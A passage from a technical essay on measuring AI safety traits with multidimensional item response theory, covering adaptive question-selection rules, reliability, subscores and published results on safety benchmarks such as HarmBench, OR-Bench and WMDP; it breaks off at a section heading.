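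This is an inference from the paper's description of its methods, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not discuss it. They do caution that the factor names summarize loading patterns and are not necessarily validated constructs. They separate the pair from refusal strictness because it does not share the trade-off with over-refusal. A wording effect would also weaken that trade-off, because it would add variation to the string-matched scores but not to the OR-Bench scores.

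Wording alone could even produce the published correlations. Suppose there is no contextual-harm trait, and each of the two scores loads 0.495 on refusal strictness and 0.58 on a separate habit of using the expected phrases. The scores then correlate at

0.495² + 0.58² = 0.58.

Factor analysis would combine strictness and wording into one factor, which correlates with refusal strictness at

0.495 / √0.58 = 0.65.

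A real trait of contextual harm could produce the same two numbers, so they cannot settle the matter.

Other research shows that safe responses don't always contain refusal phrases. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models given safety training on responses with only the reasons for declining, and no explicit refusal, were about as safe against adversarial prompts as models trained on responses with both. A judge that checks for an explicit refusal could score the first group as much less safe. Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary", because a model can respond helpfully without either refusing or providing the harmful content.

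Capability testing offers a possible precedent for a factor whose benchmarks share a scoring method. Three of the four tasks that define Burnell and colleagues' language-modeling factor are scored in bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text. The fourth, a grammar test called BLiMP, is scored differently but also loads on the factor at 0.80, so the shared metric is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Contextual harm has no comparable benchmark with a different scoring method.

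Factors and judges also overlap in the rest of the safety suite. Language models score all four benchmarks behind refusal strictness, and no kind of judge scores benchmarks in more than one factor. A scoring artifact is less plausible for refusal strictness, because Cui and colleagues found the same trade-off in a different pool of models. The two truthfulness benchmarks at least use different judges, but the suite was not designed to separate traits from scoring methods.

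Psychologists do this with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, measuring each of several traits with several methods. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) adapts the idea to language models by splitting an observed difference into the effect of the trait, the effect of the method and random error. In the safety suite, an evaluator could apply it to the stored responses without running the models again. A language model would rescore AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and string matching would rescore HarmBench. If wording explains the third factor, AdvBench should move to refusal strictness when a language model scores it, and string-matched HarmBench should move toward the original pair of AdvBench and Health-ORSC. If AdvBench and Health-ORSC still form their own factor under both scoring methods, the case for contextual harm would be much stronger.

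The remedy matters for adaptive testing because an adaptive algorithm would select the items that best measure whatever the factor represents. If the factor represents wording, the test would measure wording efficiently, and the resulting scores would be mislabeled as contextual harm.

### Honesty and hazardous knowledge are missing

Of the three traits in the proposed profile, the suite measures only refusal strictness directly. TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, and no benchmark in the suite measures honesty. The near-zero correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness is therefore not evidence that strictness and honesty are unrelated. A direct test of honesty could, for example, compare a model's answer to a neutrally posed question with its answer to the same question in a situation that gives it a reason to mislead.

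The suite also lacks a test of hazardous knowledge. Adding WMDP would not be enough to establish a separate knowledge factor, because its questions are all multiple-choice and could form a factor simply because models differ in their ability to answer such questions on any subject. General capability also likely influences WMDP scores. Hardy and colleagues found that scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, rise with model size even after accounting for the increase in the general factor, and knowledge of pathogens or cyberattacks may well do the same.

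An evaluator could separate hazardous knowledge from these influences by running the same models on WMDP, on harmless multiple-choice questions of similar difficulty, and on hazardous-knowledge questions that require a written answer. If there is a distinct hazardous-knowledge factor, scores on the two hazardous sets should still correlate after controlling for general capability and refusals. If WMDP scores correlate as strongly with scores on the harmless questions as with scores on the written hazardous ones, they add little information beyond a general capability test.

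## Choosing the next question when several traits are measured

With one trait, an adaptive test can rank the remaining questions by their Fisher information at the current estimate. With several traits, one question may be informative about strictness but useless for knowledge, while another is moderately informative about both, so the algorithm needs a rule for weighing precision on one trait against precision on another. Common rules can select different questions, and the best rule for predicting benchmark scores is not always the best one for estimating a profile of traits.

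### The information matrix

In the MIRT formula P = σ(a·θ + d), the derivative of the log-probability of a response with respect to trait k is a_k(x − P). For all the traits together this gives the list (x − P)a, which has mean zero and covariance matrix

I(θ) = P(1 − P)aaᵀ.

The entry in row k and column l of aaᵀ is a_k·a_l. Each diagonal entry of I(θ) is therefore the ordinary 2PL information about one trait, and each off-diagonal entry reflects how much the response mixes two traits. Under local independence, the information matrices of separate questions add. The inverse of their sum is approximately the covariance matrix of the errors in the trait estimates, so the square roots of its diagonal entries are approximate standard errors.

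A single response gives information only about the weighted sum a·θ. The earlier hazardous-knowledge question has loadings of −0.8 on θR and 1.6 on θK. When P = 0.5, its information matrix has diagonal entries of 0.16 for strictness and 0.64 for knowledge, and off-diagonal entries of −0.32. The determinant, 0.16 × 0.64 − 0.32², is zero, so the matrix has no inverse and neither trait has a finite standard error. Asking more questions with the same loadings does not change this, but adding one harmful request that loads only on strictness makes the matrix invertible.

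### Rules for comparing candidates

Suppose a test has accumulated 4 units of information about strictness and 1 unit about knowledge, with zeros off the diagonal of the information matrix. The standard errors are then 0.5 and 1. The algorithm has three candidate questions left, each with P = 0.5. One is a plain harmful request and one is a plain knowledge question. The third is a disguised harmful request, which a model is more likely to decline if it is strict and if it knows enough to recognize the danger.

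| Candidate | Loadings (θR, θK) | Trace of its matrix | Determinant of the total multiplied by | Sum of the two error variances afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (2, 0) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| Knowledge question | (0, 1.6) | 0.64 | 1.64 | 0.86 |
| Disguised request | (1.4, 1.4) | 0.98 | 1.61 | 0.93 |

The trace rule sums the diagonal entries of the candidate's own matrix, so it selects the harmful request. Because this sum leaves out what the test has already measured, the rule will keep selecting strictness questions with high loadings as long as the bank contains them, however uncertain the knowledge estimate is.

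D-optimality maximizes the determinant of the total matrix instead. Segall (1996), in *Multidimensional Adaptive Testing*, justifies this geometrically. The uncertainty about all the traits forms an ellipsoid around the current estimate, and its volume is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant. If J is the information accumulated so far, a new question multiplies the determinant by

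1 + P(1 − P)aᵀJ⁻¹a.

The inverse J⁻¹ weights each loading by the current uncertainty about its trait. For the harmful request the factor is 1 + 0.25 × 4 × 0.25 = 1.25, and for the knowledge question it is 1 + 0.25 × 2.56 × 1 = 1.64. The knowledge question is chosen despite its smaller loading because the variance of the knowledge estimate is four times as large.

A-optimality minimizes the sum of the error variances, which is the trace of the inverse matrix, and it also selects the knowledge question. D-optimality makes the same choices whichever axes are used, even if the traits have no clear meaning, because replacing θ with Tθ multiplies every candidate's determinant by the same constant. A-optimality's choices depend on the axes, so it needs traits on a sensible scale, but it lets an evaluator give more weight to the trait that matters most, for example by counting the variance of θK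 twice.

Mulder and van der Linden (2009), in *Multidimensional Adaptive Testing with Optimal Design Criteria for Item Selection*, compared these rules in simulations with two traits. They simulated 900 tests per rule, each with five fixed questions followed by 30 selected from a bank of 200. The mean squared error, averaged over the two traits, was 0.89 with random questions, 0.44 with D-optimality and 0.43 with A-optimality. They advise against E-optimality, which maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix and had an error of 1.08, worse than random selection. The smallest eigenvalue can stay the same even when a question would reduce both standard errors. For example, if the accumulated matrix has 3 on the diagonal and 2 off it, a question with equal loadings on both traits leaves the smallest eigenvalue at 1, however large the loadings are.

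They also found that D- and A-optimality tend to favor questions that measure a single trait. This may not carry over to safety questions, because no question in their simulated bank had a negative loading. With the same accumulated matrix (3s on the diagonal, 2s off it) and P = 0.5, a question with loadings (1.4, 1.4) multiplies the determinant by 1.20, one with (2, 0) by 1.60, and one with (1.4, −1.4) by 1.98.

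V-optimality, which Krumdick and colleagues adopted after it worked best in their preliminary experiments, minimizes the variance of predictions on a chosen set of target questions. Suppose the target set has twenty harmful requests for every knowledge question, all with equal loadings on their own trait. V-optimality then minimizes a quantity proportional to 20 times the variance of θR plus the variance of θK. In the example, this sum starts at 6.00 and would fall to 5.00 with the harmful request, 5.32 with the disguised request or 5.61 with the knowledge question. V-optimality therefore selects the harmful request, although strictness is already the better-measured trait. This suits someone who wants to predict the score on that target set, but in a profile, how precisely the test measures each trait would depend on the number of questions in each benchmark.

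### Adding a prior

D-optimality needs help at the start of a test. With three traits, the determinant is zero until the test contains at least three questions, so the rule cannot rank the candidates for the first two places. Mulder and van der Linden's five fixed questions avoided this problem. Segall solves it by adding the inverse of the traits' prior covariance matrix, which for standardized traits is the correlation matrix Φ. The algorithm selects the question that maximizes

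det(J + P(1 − P)aaᵀ + Φ⁻¹),

with P calculated at the most probable trait values given the prior and the responses so far. *A LASSO-Based Method for Detecting Item-Trait Patterns of Replenished Items* uses a Bayesian A-optimality that adds the same term before taking the inverse.

The prior also prevents extreme early estimates, which can lead the rules to select poor questions. If a model has declined its first few requests, an estimate based on the responses alone may be very high or even infinite. For a model estimated at θR = 2, a request with d = 0 and a loading of 2 appears to provide 0.07 units of information, and one with a loading of 1 appears to provide 0.10. The algorithm would then select the less discriminating request because of an estimate that rests on almost no evidence.

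### When only some of the traits matter

An evaluator may want to measure only a model's hazardous knowledge. Mulder and van der Linden call the other traits nuisances, and recommend applying the selection rule only to the error variances of the traits of interest. With one trait of interest, this means choosing the question that most reduces its error variance. In their simulations, the error for that trait fell from 0.43 under ordinary D-optimality to 0.38, while the error for the other trait rose from 0.45 to 0.53.

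This rule sometimes selects a question about the nuisance trait, which can be the right choice in safety tests. Suppose every available knowledge question has the loadings −0.8 and 1.6, the traits are independent with variance 1, and P is always 0.5. After five knowledge questions, the variance of θK is 0.36. A sixth would lower it to 0.34, but a harmful request that loads 1.5 on strictness alone would lower it to 0.32, because knowing how strict the model is makes it clearer how many of its lost points were refusals. With knowledge questions alone, the standard error of the knowledge estimate could never fall below 0.45, however many were asked.

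### Borrowing between correlated traits

The term Φ⁻¹ allows an answer about one trait to change the estimate of another. In Segall's simulations, based on an aptitude battery of the US armed forces, multidimensional adaptive tests were at least as reliable as separate one-trait adaptive tests and used about one-third fewer questions.

A safety test could not count on a similar saving. If two traits correlate at r, knowing one of them exactly removes a fraction r² of the variance of the other. The remaining variance is 1 − r², so borrowing is worth at most 1/(1 − r²) − 1 units of information. The last column below converts this into well-matched questions with a loading of 1.5, which provide 0.56 units each:

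| Correlation | Variance removed | Information gained | Questions saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| 0.65 | 42% | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 4.26 | 7.6 |

Refusal strictness and contextual harm have a correlation of 0.65 in the safety suite, so borrowing information between them would save one or two of the roughly twenty questions needed for a standard error of 0.3. Borrowing between strictness and truthfulness would save nothing, because their correlation is only 0.01. Simulations in *LASSO-Based Pattern Recognition for Replenished Items With Graded Responses* also show a modest benefit with Bayesian A-optimality, where the typical error of the trait estimates was 6 to 10 percent lower when the traits were correlated than when they were independent.

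The larger concern is that estimates are pulled toward the usual relationship between traits, and this pull can be strong for an unusual model. Suppose strictness and knowledge correlate at 0.65 in the calibration pool, perhaps because the developers with the most knowledgeable models also train them hardest to refuse. Someone then removes the refusal training from a knowledgeable model, leaving it with θR = −2 and θK = 1. Once the test has established the model's strictness, its starting estimate of the model's knowledge is 0.65 × (−2) = −1.3, far below the true value.

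Under a normal approximation, the test would recover slowly. After five well-matched questions that load 1.5 on knowledge alone, the expected knowledge estimate is 0.12 with borrowing and 0.74 without it, with reported standard errors of 0.47 and 0.51. Borrowing makes the estimate look more precise but more than triples its error. After twenty questions, the estimates are 0.69 and 0.92. A safety test most needs to detect a knowledgeable model with no inclination to refuse, so the small saving in questions does not justify the added error here. An evaluator could still use the correlation to choose questions but leave it out of the final estimates, and ask more questions if the estimates with and without it differ widely.

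Even without correlations, a prior pulls estimates for extreme models toward the average. Fink, König and Frey (2026), in *Multidimensional Bayesian adaptive testing*, simulated tests of three traits with a bank of 300 questions, half of which measured more than one trait. Segall's method, which treats the item parameters as exact, overestimated low trait values and underestimated high ones. Their alternative stores 4,000 plausible sets of item parameters from calibration and averages the determinant over a sample of these and of plausible trait values. It reduced the bias in tests of 30 and 60 questions, most of all at the extremes, and each step took about 0.4 seconds. Segall's method was slightly more accurate for average test-takers.

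The smallest calibration sample in these simulations had 250 responses per question, nearly twice the 134 models available for the multidimensional safety fits. The averaging also does not make the test avoid questions with uncertain loadings. The average of a squared loading is at least the square of the average loading, so at P = 0.5, uncertainty slightly raises a question's estimated information.

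### Content quotas

A selection rule ensures coverage only of the traits in the response model. If every harmful request loads on a single strictness trait, the algorithm treats requests about chemical weapons and requests for harassment as interchangeable. If the harassment requests have the highest loadings, a short test might contain nothing else, and a model that declines everything except help with chemical weapons would appear strict. The algorithm also has no preference between harmful and harmless requests, because information depends on the square of the loading. It could estimate strictness from harmful requests alone, leaving the evaluator with no direct evidence of over-refusal.

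The usual way to balance content is to set a quota for each type. Segall points out that quotas waste questions when content is correlated with difficulty. If the chemistry questions in a science test are the hardest, asking a weak student a fixed number of them provides little information. Segall instead proposes treating each content area as a separate trait, highly correlated with the others, so that the selection rule favors areas where the estimates are still uncertain. But this greatly increases the number of loadings to calibrate, and there are already barely enough language models to calibrate three or four traits.

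Quotas are therefore more practical for a safety test. But filling them one question at a time can leave the algorithm at the end with no questions that meet the quotas, or only very uninformative ones. *Multidimensional adaptive testing with constraints on test content* (2002) avoids this with shadow tests. Before each question, an optimization program assembles a complete test that meets all the quotas and includes the questions already asked. The algorithm picks its next question from that test, then repeats the process after the answer. The same program could enforce limits, such as at most one OR-Bench prompt from each original toxic request, which would also protect local independence.

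### When to stop

For a profile, the natural stopping rule is a target standard error for each trait, calculated from the inverse of the whole matrix. In the example with five mixed knowledge questions, the diagonal entry for knowledge is 4.2 including the prior. Using that entry alone gives 1/√4.2 = 0.49, which is too small because it ignores the uncertainty in strictness. Inverting the whole matrix gives the correct standard error, √0.36 = 0.60.

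Traits will usually reach their targets at different times. If strictness has reached its target and knowledge has not, ordinary D-optimality may keep selecting questions about strictness. The algorithm should then switch to the version of the rule that treats strictness as a nuisance, which selects strictness questions only when they help to measure knowledge. The test also needs a maximum length, since the bank may not contain enough informative questions for an extreme model.

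Some evaluators need only a decision, such as whether a model's hazardous knowledge exceeds a limit. *Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing for Classifying Examinees With Within-Dimensionality* (van Groen, Eggen and Veldkamp, 2016) makes such decisions with the sequential probability ratio test. The test compares how probable the responses would be if the trait level were just above the cutoff and if it were just below, and stops when the ratio of the two probabilities is large or small enough.

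Suppose the cutoff is θK = 0, the comparison points are 0.3 and −0.3, and each question has a loading of 1.5 and d = 0. A correct answer multiplies the ratio by e^0.45, or 1.57, and a wrong answer divides it by the same amount. With error rates of about 5 percent, the test stops when the ratio reaches 19 or 1/19. This takes seven more correct answers than wrong ones, or seven more wrong than correct. A model at θK = 2 would need about eight questions on average, and a model at the cutoff would need about 49.

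Van Groen and colleagues apply this test to several traits by first combining them into a weighted sum, the reference composite. That is reasonable for a school exam where all the skills count toward passing, but in a safety test, a composite of knowledge and strictness could place a knowledgeable model below the limit because it refuses a lot. The decision should rest on θK itself, with strictness treated as a nuisance parameter.

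### Results from capability tests

Krumdick and colleagues tested multidimensional selection on a wide range of capability tasks. They calibrated the questions on 55 models, ran the adaptive test on ten others, and repeated this for 20 random splits. They used questions from one group of tasks to predict performance on another. The average error on the unseen tasks was below 7 percent after 16 questions and below 6 percent after 128.

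After 16 questions, a one-trait 2PL that selected questions by Fisher information was about as accurate overall as the multidimensional version. It was better on the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD and worse on the mathematics benchmark MATH. After 128 questions, the multidimensional version was more accurate on every task. When the test and the prediction concerned a single task, the extra traits hardly mattered. The errors after 16 questions were 5.46 percent with several traits and 5.39 percent with one. Multidimensional selection therefore seems most useful in longer tests that cover varied material. A test for a safety profile covers varied material but may be short.

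Krumdick and colleagues also divided each question's V-optimality score by the number of tokens it was likely to use. This cut the number of tokens needed to reach a 7 percent error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing questions only because they were likely to use the fewest tokens worked badly. The method might suit a safety test that mixes multiple-choice questions with requests that call for long answers, as long as quotas prevent it from dropping the long-answer requests altogether.

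Arda and colleagues ran an adaptive test of 100 skills on 200 models that were not used to train SkillEval. Their algorithm scores each question by multiplying P(1 − P) by the number of skills that the Q-matrix assigns to it. This is the trace rule with every relevant loading set to 1, so it does not account for how precisely the test has already measured each skill. Even so, 20 adaptively chosen answers predicted benchmark scores with an average error of 0.061, the same as 100 randomly chosen ones. The error was 0.095 using the prior alone and 0.042 using all 7,618 available answers.

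The profiles improved much more slowly than the score predictions. Arda and colleagues correlated the models' estimates on each skill with estimates based on every available answer. The average correlation was 0.42 after 20 adaptive answers, 0.53 after 100 and 0.66 after 500. A test can therefore predict scores well while its skill estimates are still unreliable. Three traits should take far fewer answers to estimate than 100 skills, but an evaluator who wants a profile should check the trait estimates as well as the score predictions.

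The production study by She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, concerns successive versions of a single system, a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. A full run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. She and Lin calibrated the questions on 287 runs from the first four weeks and tested the methods on 287 later runs. The table gives the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points:

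| Questions asked | Random | Fixed subset | One-trait adaptive | Multidimensional adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The multidimensional test used D-optimality and was the most accurate of these methods at every length. Some of its advantage over the one-trait test may come from estimating each question's loadings rather than from measuring more traits. The one-trait test used the Rasch model, which gives every question the same discrimination. With 50 questions or fewer, the one-trait adaptive test did worse than random selection. A comparison with a one-trait 2PL model would have separated the effect of the loadings from that of the extra traits.

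She and Lin nevertheless deployed the fixed subsets, which cover the range of difficulty evenly. Their evaluation system runs questions in parallel, but an adaptive test must wait for each answer before choosing the next question. Fixed subsets also make the workload predictable and let developers compare two versions of the agent question by question. Without recalibration, the subsets beat random sampling at 11 of 12 test lengths on 299 runs from five other families of agents. They did not test whether the adaptive method transfers as well.

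A safety team would face the same practical constraints, particularly if it wants to check whether a new version of a model still declines the same requests. It could compromise by choosing questions in batches. A question's information matrix depends on the current trait estimates but not on the answer, so the algorithm can select one question, add its expected information to the total, and select the next before the model answers either. A test of 100 questions in batches of ten would need ten rounds, and one batch could be a fixed set that every version receives.

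## How precise the resulting profile is

The three numbers in a profile are useful only with their margins of error. About ten well-matched questions per trait are enough to rank a varied pool of models, but not to separate two similar ones. They also provide little information about a model that passes nearly every question in the bank.

### Standard error and reliability

With several traits, each standard error comes from the inverse of the total information matrix. The calculation is simplest when the traits are uncorrelated and each question loads on only one of them. With a standard normal prior, the standard error is then

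SE = 1/√(1 + I),

where I is the total Fisher information from the questions for that trait, and the 1 is the information in the prior. Spagliardi and colleagues use this formula in their adaptive tests. It treats the remaining uncertainty as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation after only a few responses.

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences between models. Before the test, the variance of the trait is 1. Afterwards SE² of it remains unexplained, so the reliability is 1 − SE², or I/(1 + I). For a whole pool, SE² is averaged over the models. Ten questions with a discrimination of 1.5 give these results:

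| Chance of earning each point | Information | Standard error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.63 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 3.60 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

This is why saturated benchmarks, on which most models pass almost everything, measure poorly. At a pass probability of 0.95, a test would need 53 questions to match the precision of ten at 0.50. An adaptive test can select harder questions, but a saturated bank has few of them. Precision can also differ between traits within one profile. For a very knowledgeable model, the same number of questions might give a standard error of 0.39 for strictness and 0.70 for knowledge.

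The standard error of an ordinary pass rate over ten questions is √(P(1 − P)/10), which is 0.16 at P = 0.50 and 0.07 at P = 0.95. The pass rate looks more precise on the saturated benchmark because it barely changes with the trait there, and for the same reason a small error in the pass rate corresponds to a large error in θ. *GIM* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, points out that the formula also treats every item as equally informative.

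Even with a reliability of 0.85, a comparison of two models has a wide margin of error. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.39, their difference has a standard error of 0.55, and the estimates must differ by about 1.1 standard deviations before a 95 percent interval for the difference excludes zero.

Reliability also depends on the pool of models being compared. Suppose an evaluator compares only recent models from the leading developers, and their strictness has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. The same ten questions at P = 0.50 still provide 5.63 units of information, but the prior variance is now 0.25 and the remaining variance is 1/(4 + 5.63) = 0.104. Reliability falls to 1 − 0.104/0.25, or about 0.58. Reliability estimated from a pool that mixes old and new models will therefore be too high for a narrower comparison.

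Spagliardi and colleagues see an advantage in using IRT on saturated benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues written by people, 67 of 77 models have safety scores above 0.95, but their estimated traits range from 1.19 to 6.06. Models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can be almost five units apart. The first fails 43 items and the second fails one, so the difference between them is surely real, but its size is much less certain. If every item had a discrimination of 1.5 and each model were equally likely to pass every item, the standard error would be 0.10 for the first model and 0.55 for the second, even after 1,000 items. The two models would be hard to tell apart at all on a short test. On ten random items, the weaker model would get a perfect score about 64 percent of the time and the stronger one 99 percent of the time.

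### Does each trait need its own score?

A subscore, the score for one part of a test, can measure performance on that part less accurately than an estimate based on the total score. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2005) proposed guidelines for deciding when a subscore is worth reporting, and *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) explains the resulting method. A test-taker's true subscore is the average they would get over many parallel versions of that part. It can be estimated from the observed subscore or from the total score. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) measures the accuracy of each estimate. It is 0 for giving every test-taker the average subscore and 1 for a perfect estimate. The observed subscore's PRMSE equals its reliability, and the subscore adds value only if this is higher than the total score's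 PRMSE.

Their example is a 120-question test for prospective teachers, with 30 questions on each of four subjects:

| Subject | PRMSE from the subscore | PRMSE from the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only the mathematics score adds value. In a survey of 25 tests in use, 16 had no subscore that did. Simulations suggested that, to add value, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a correlation with other subscores, corrected for measurement error, below about 0.85.

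The same calculation works for two safety traits. Suppose a test measures each with reliability α, and the traits have variance 1 and correlation r. The error variance of each score is e = (1 − α)/α. The total has variance 2 + 2r + 2e and covariance 1 + r with the first trait, so its PRMSE for that trait is

(1 + r)² / (2 + 2r + 2e).

The next table applies this to the two reliabilities from the ten-question example. It uses the safety suite's correlations of refusal strictness with truthfulness (0.01) and with contextual harm (0.65).

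| Correlation between the traits | PRMSE of the total when α = 0.85 | PRMSE of the total when α = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

Separate scores for strictness and truthfulness easily pass the test, even on saturated questions. Separate scores for strictness and contextual harm pass if the questions match the model's level (0.85 against 0.75). They fail if the benchmark is saturated (0.52 against 0.53), and an evaluator would then estimate each trait slightly better from the sum of both scores.

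Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut for use before a test is final. They estimate the ratio of the two PRMSEs as

1.15 + 0.51r₁ − 0.67r₂,

where r₁ is the subscore's reliability and r₂ is its error-corrected correlation with the rest of the test. A subscore is worth reporting if the ratio exceeds 1. With a correlation of 0.65, the equation gives 1.15 for the well-matched questions and 0.98 for the saturated ones, almost the same as the exact ratios of 1.14 and 0.98.

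These decisions are less certain than the figures suggest. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method ignores the sampling variability of its estimates, and Sinharay (2019) showed how to replace the simple comparison with statistical tests. The problem is serious with 134 models. Even if the models were independent and 0.65 were an ordinary correlation, its 95 percent interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.74. The PRMSE of the total for the saturated questions could then be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.57, a range that includes 0.52.

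Sinharay and colleagues also show that unreliable subscores can mislead people who act on them. They divided the mathematics and science questions from the teachers' test into three roughly parallel forms, each with ten questions per subject. The subscores were about as reliable as the saturated safety test, with reliabilities between 0.46 and 0.60. On the first form, 384 people scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science. On each of the other forms, only 68 percent of them did better in mathematics than in science. Another 373 people scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science on the first form, and only about half of them did better in science on the other forms. Part of the difference between the two groups arises because the mathematics questions were easier on average. Still, a developer who retrains a model because a profile from a short test shows high strictness and low truthfulness could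 be reacting to noise.

Combining the subscore with the total often estimates the true subscore more accurately than using either alone. For the teachers' test, the combination raised the PRMSE to between 0.79 and 0.87, depending on the subject. Scores from a MIRT model with correlated traits are about as accurate, because they use information from the rest of the test in much the same way. The drawback is again that an unusually high or low subscore is pulled toward the value the total predicts. For example, one hypothetical candidate scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics, far below the average of 19.4, but has a nearly average total. The candidate's estimated true mathematics score is 13.1 from the subscore alone, 18.3 from the total alone and 14.4 from the combination.

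### Three fixed tests of 25 questions

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-question test for each of their three factors, choosing questions that are informative across the range of models. In each of 20 random splits, they calibrated the questions on 75 percent of the models and tested them on the rest. For comparison, they drew random sets with as many questions from each benchmark as the chosen set. They predicted full scores from both kinds of set with the same type of regression, so any difference should come from the choice of questions.

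| Factor | Error, chosen questions | Error, random questions | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Together the three tests contain 75 questions, less than 2 percent of the suite. Choosing questions carefully improves the ranking a lot for truthfulness, somewhat for refusal strictness and hardly at all for contextual harm. Most of the reduction in questions is therefore possible because the benchmarks are redundant, and would also be possible with a random subset. Truthfulness also needs its own questions. When the researchers spread the same number of questions over a single test of all eight benchmarks, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

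Adaptive selection helps most in very short tests. With about ten questions, it estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench's hard subset with 18 to 34 percent less error than random selection, and the rank correlations were between 0.92 and 0.94. With 25 questions, the advantage was 4 to 21 percent. By 50 questions, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for an average of all eight benchmarks with their directions aligned, where random selection needed about 55 questions to match the error of 25 adaptively selected ones.

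Part of the reason is that the adaptive test and the benchmark weight questions differently. A random sample estimates the average over all questions, and its error keeps shrinking as the sample grows. An adaptive test estimates a trait from the most discriminating questions, then converts that estimate to a score. More questions make the trait estimate more precise, but they do not remove errors in the conversion.

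The rank correlations for ten adaptive questions are about what the reliability formula predicts. The correlation between an estimate and the true trait is the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.85 gives a correlation of 0.92. A short test can therefore rank a varied pool well and still leave a standard error of 0.39 for each model. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and similarly conclude that a subset of questions can preserve the overall ranking but still distort the gaps between models or reverse the order of two close ones. They recommend leaving a comparison unresolved if the questions cannot reliably separate the two models.

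### Six safety benchmarks, tested separately

Spagliardi and colleagues tested how few adaptively chosen questions would reproduce the full ranking of models with a correlation of at least 0.90. They used existing results for 77 to 82 models on four benchmarks and ran 29 models on two more, SafetyBench and WMDP's biology questions, for about $100. For each benchmark, they held out ten random models, calibrated on the rest, and averaged the results over 70 to 100 such splits. The last column shows the plain pass rate on the same number of random questions.

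| Benchmark | Questions in full | Adaptive questions needed | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

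The figure of six questions for AIR-Bench depends on the details of the analysis. The abstract that Spagliardi and colleagues published for the ICML conference reports a saving of 99.7 percent, which leaves about 17 questions. AIR-Bench has 314 narrow categories of risk, and six questions cannot cover them all. They can reproduce an overall ranking only because models that are safer in one category tend to be safer in others, and they would miss a model with an unusual weakness in one category.

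A correlation of 0.90 is also a modest standard with ten models. Two separate pairs of models, with the models in each pair two ranks apart, could trade places and the correlation would still be 0.90. If one of those models is near the release threshold, the error could change the decision.

For a hazardous-knowledge score, adaptive selection helped only a little. On the WMDP questions, 78 random questions gave a correlation of 0.86, and at 234 questions the two methods were almost equal, at 0.92 and 0.91. With ten of the 29 models held out, each calibration used only 19 models for 1,273 questions, so many of the questions that seemed best were probably ordinary ones whose discrimination had been overestimated.

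The same problem may explain the results on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with nine times as many questions and the same small pool. After 19 questions, the correlation was about 0.71 with adaptive selection and 0.46 with random selection. But random selection reached 0.90 after about 556 questions, and adaptive selection had not reached it after 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest predicting the benefit of adaptive testing from how much discrimination varies between questions, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This value is 0.97 for WMDP, 0.93 for SafetyBench and 0.46 for SimpleSafetyTests. They describe the method as a rule of thumb, and it fails on SafetyBench, where random selection is eventually better despite the high value, and on SimpleSafetyTests, where adaptive selection helps despite the low value. Calibration error also makes discriminations look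 more varied, so a small pool could produce a high value even when all the questions discriminate equally well.

On HarmBench, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten adaptive questions gave clearly smaller errors in models' scores than ten random ones. Spagliardi and colleagues compared how well the two methods ranked models and found no clear advantage for adaptive questions at 17. Both results can be right, because a method can improve the scores without changing the order of the models, and the two safety studies also used different pools of models.

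Random selection is therefore a strong alternative to adaptive selection. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), BestRand, a method based on random subsets, performed best when only a few models were available to construct the test, and remained comparable to the best other methods with hundreds or thousands of models. Ling and colleagues note that methods based on earlier models' responses can also lose their advantage when new models are much stronger. An evaluator who reports a saving from adaptive testing should always also report how well randomly selected questions would have performed.

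### How opposed scores spoil a composite

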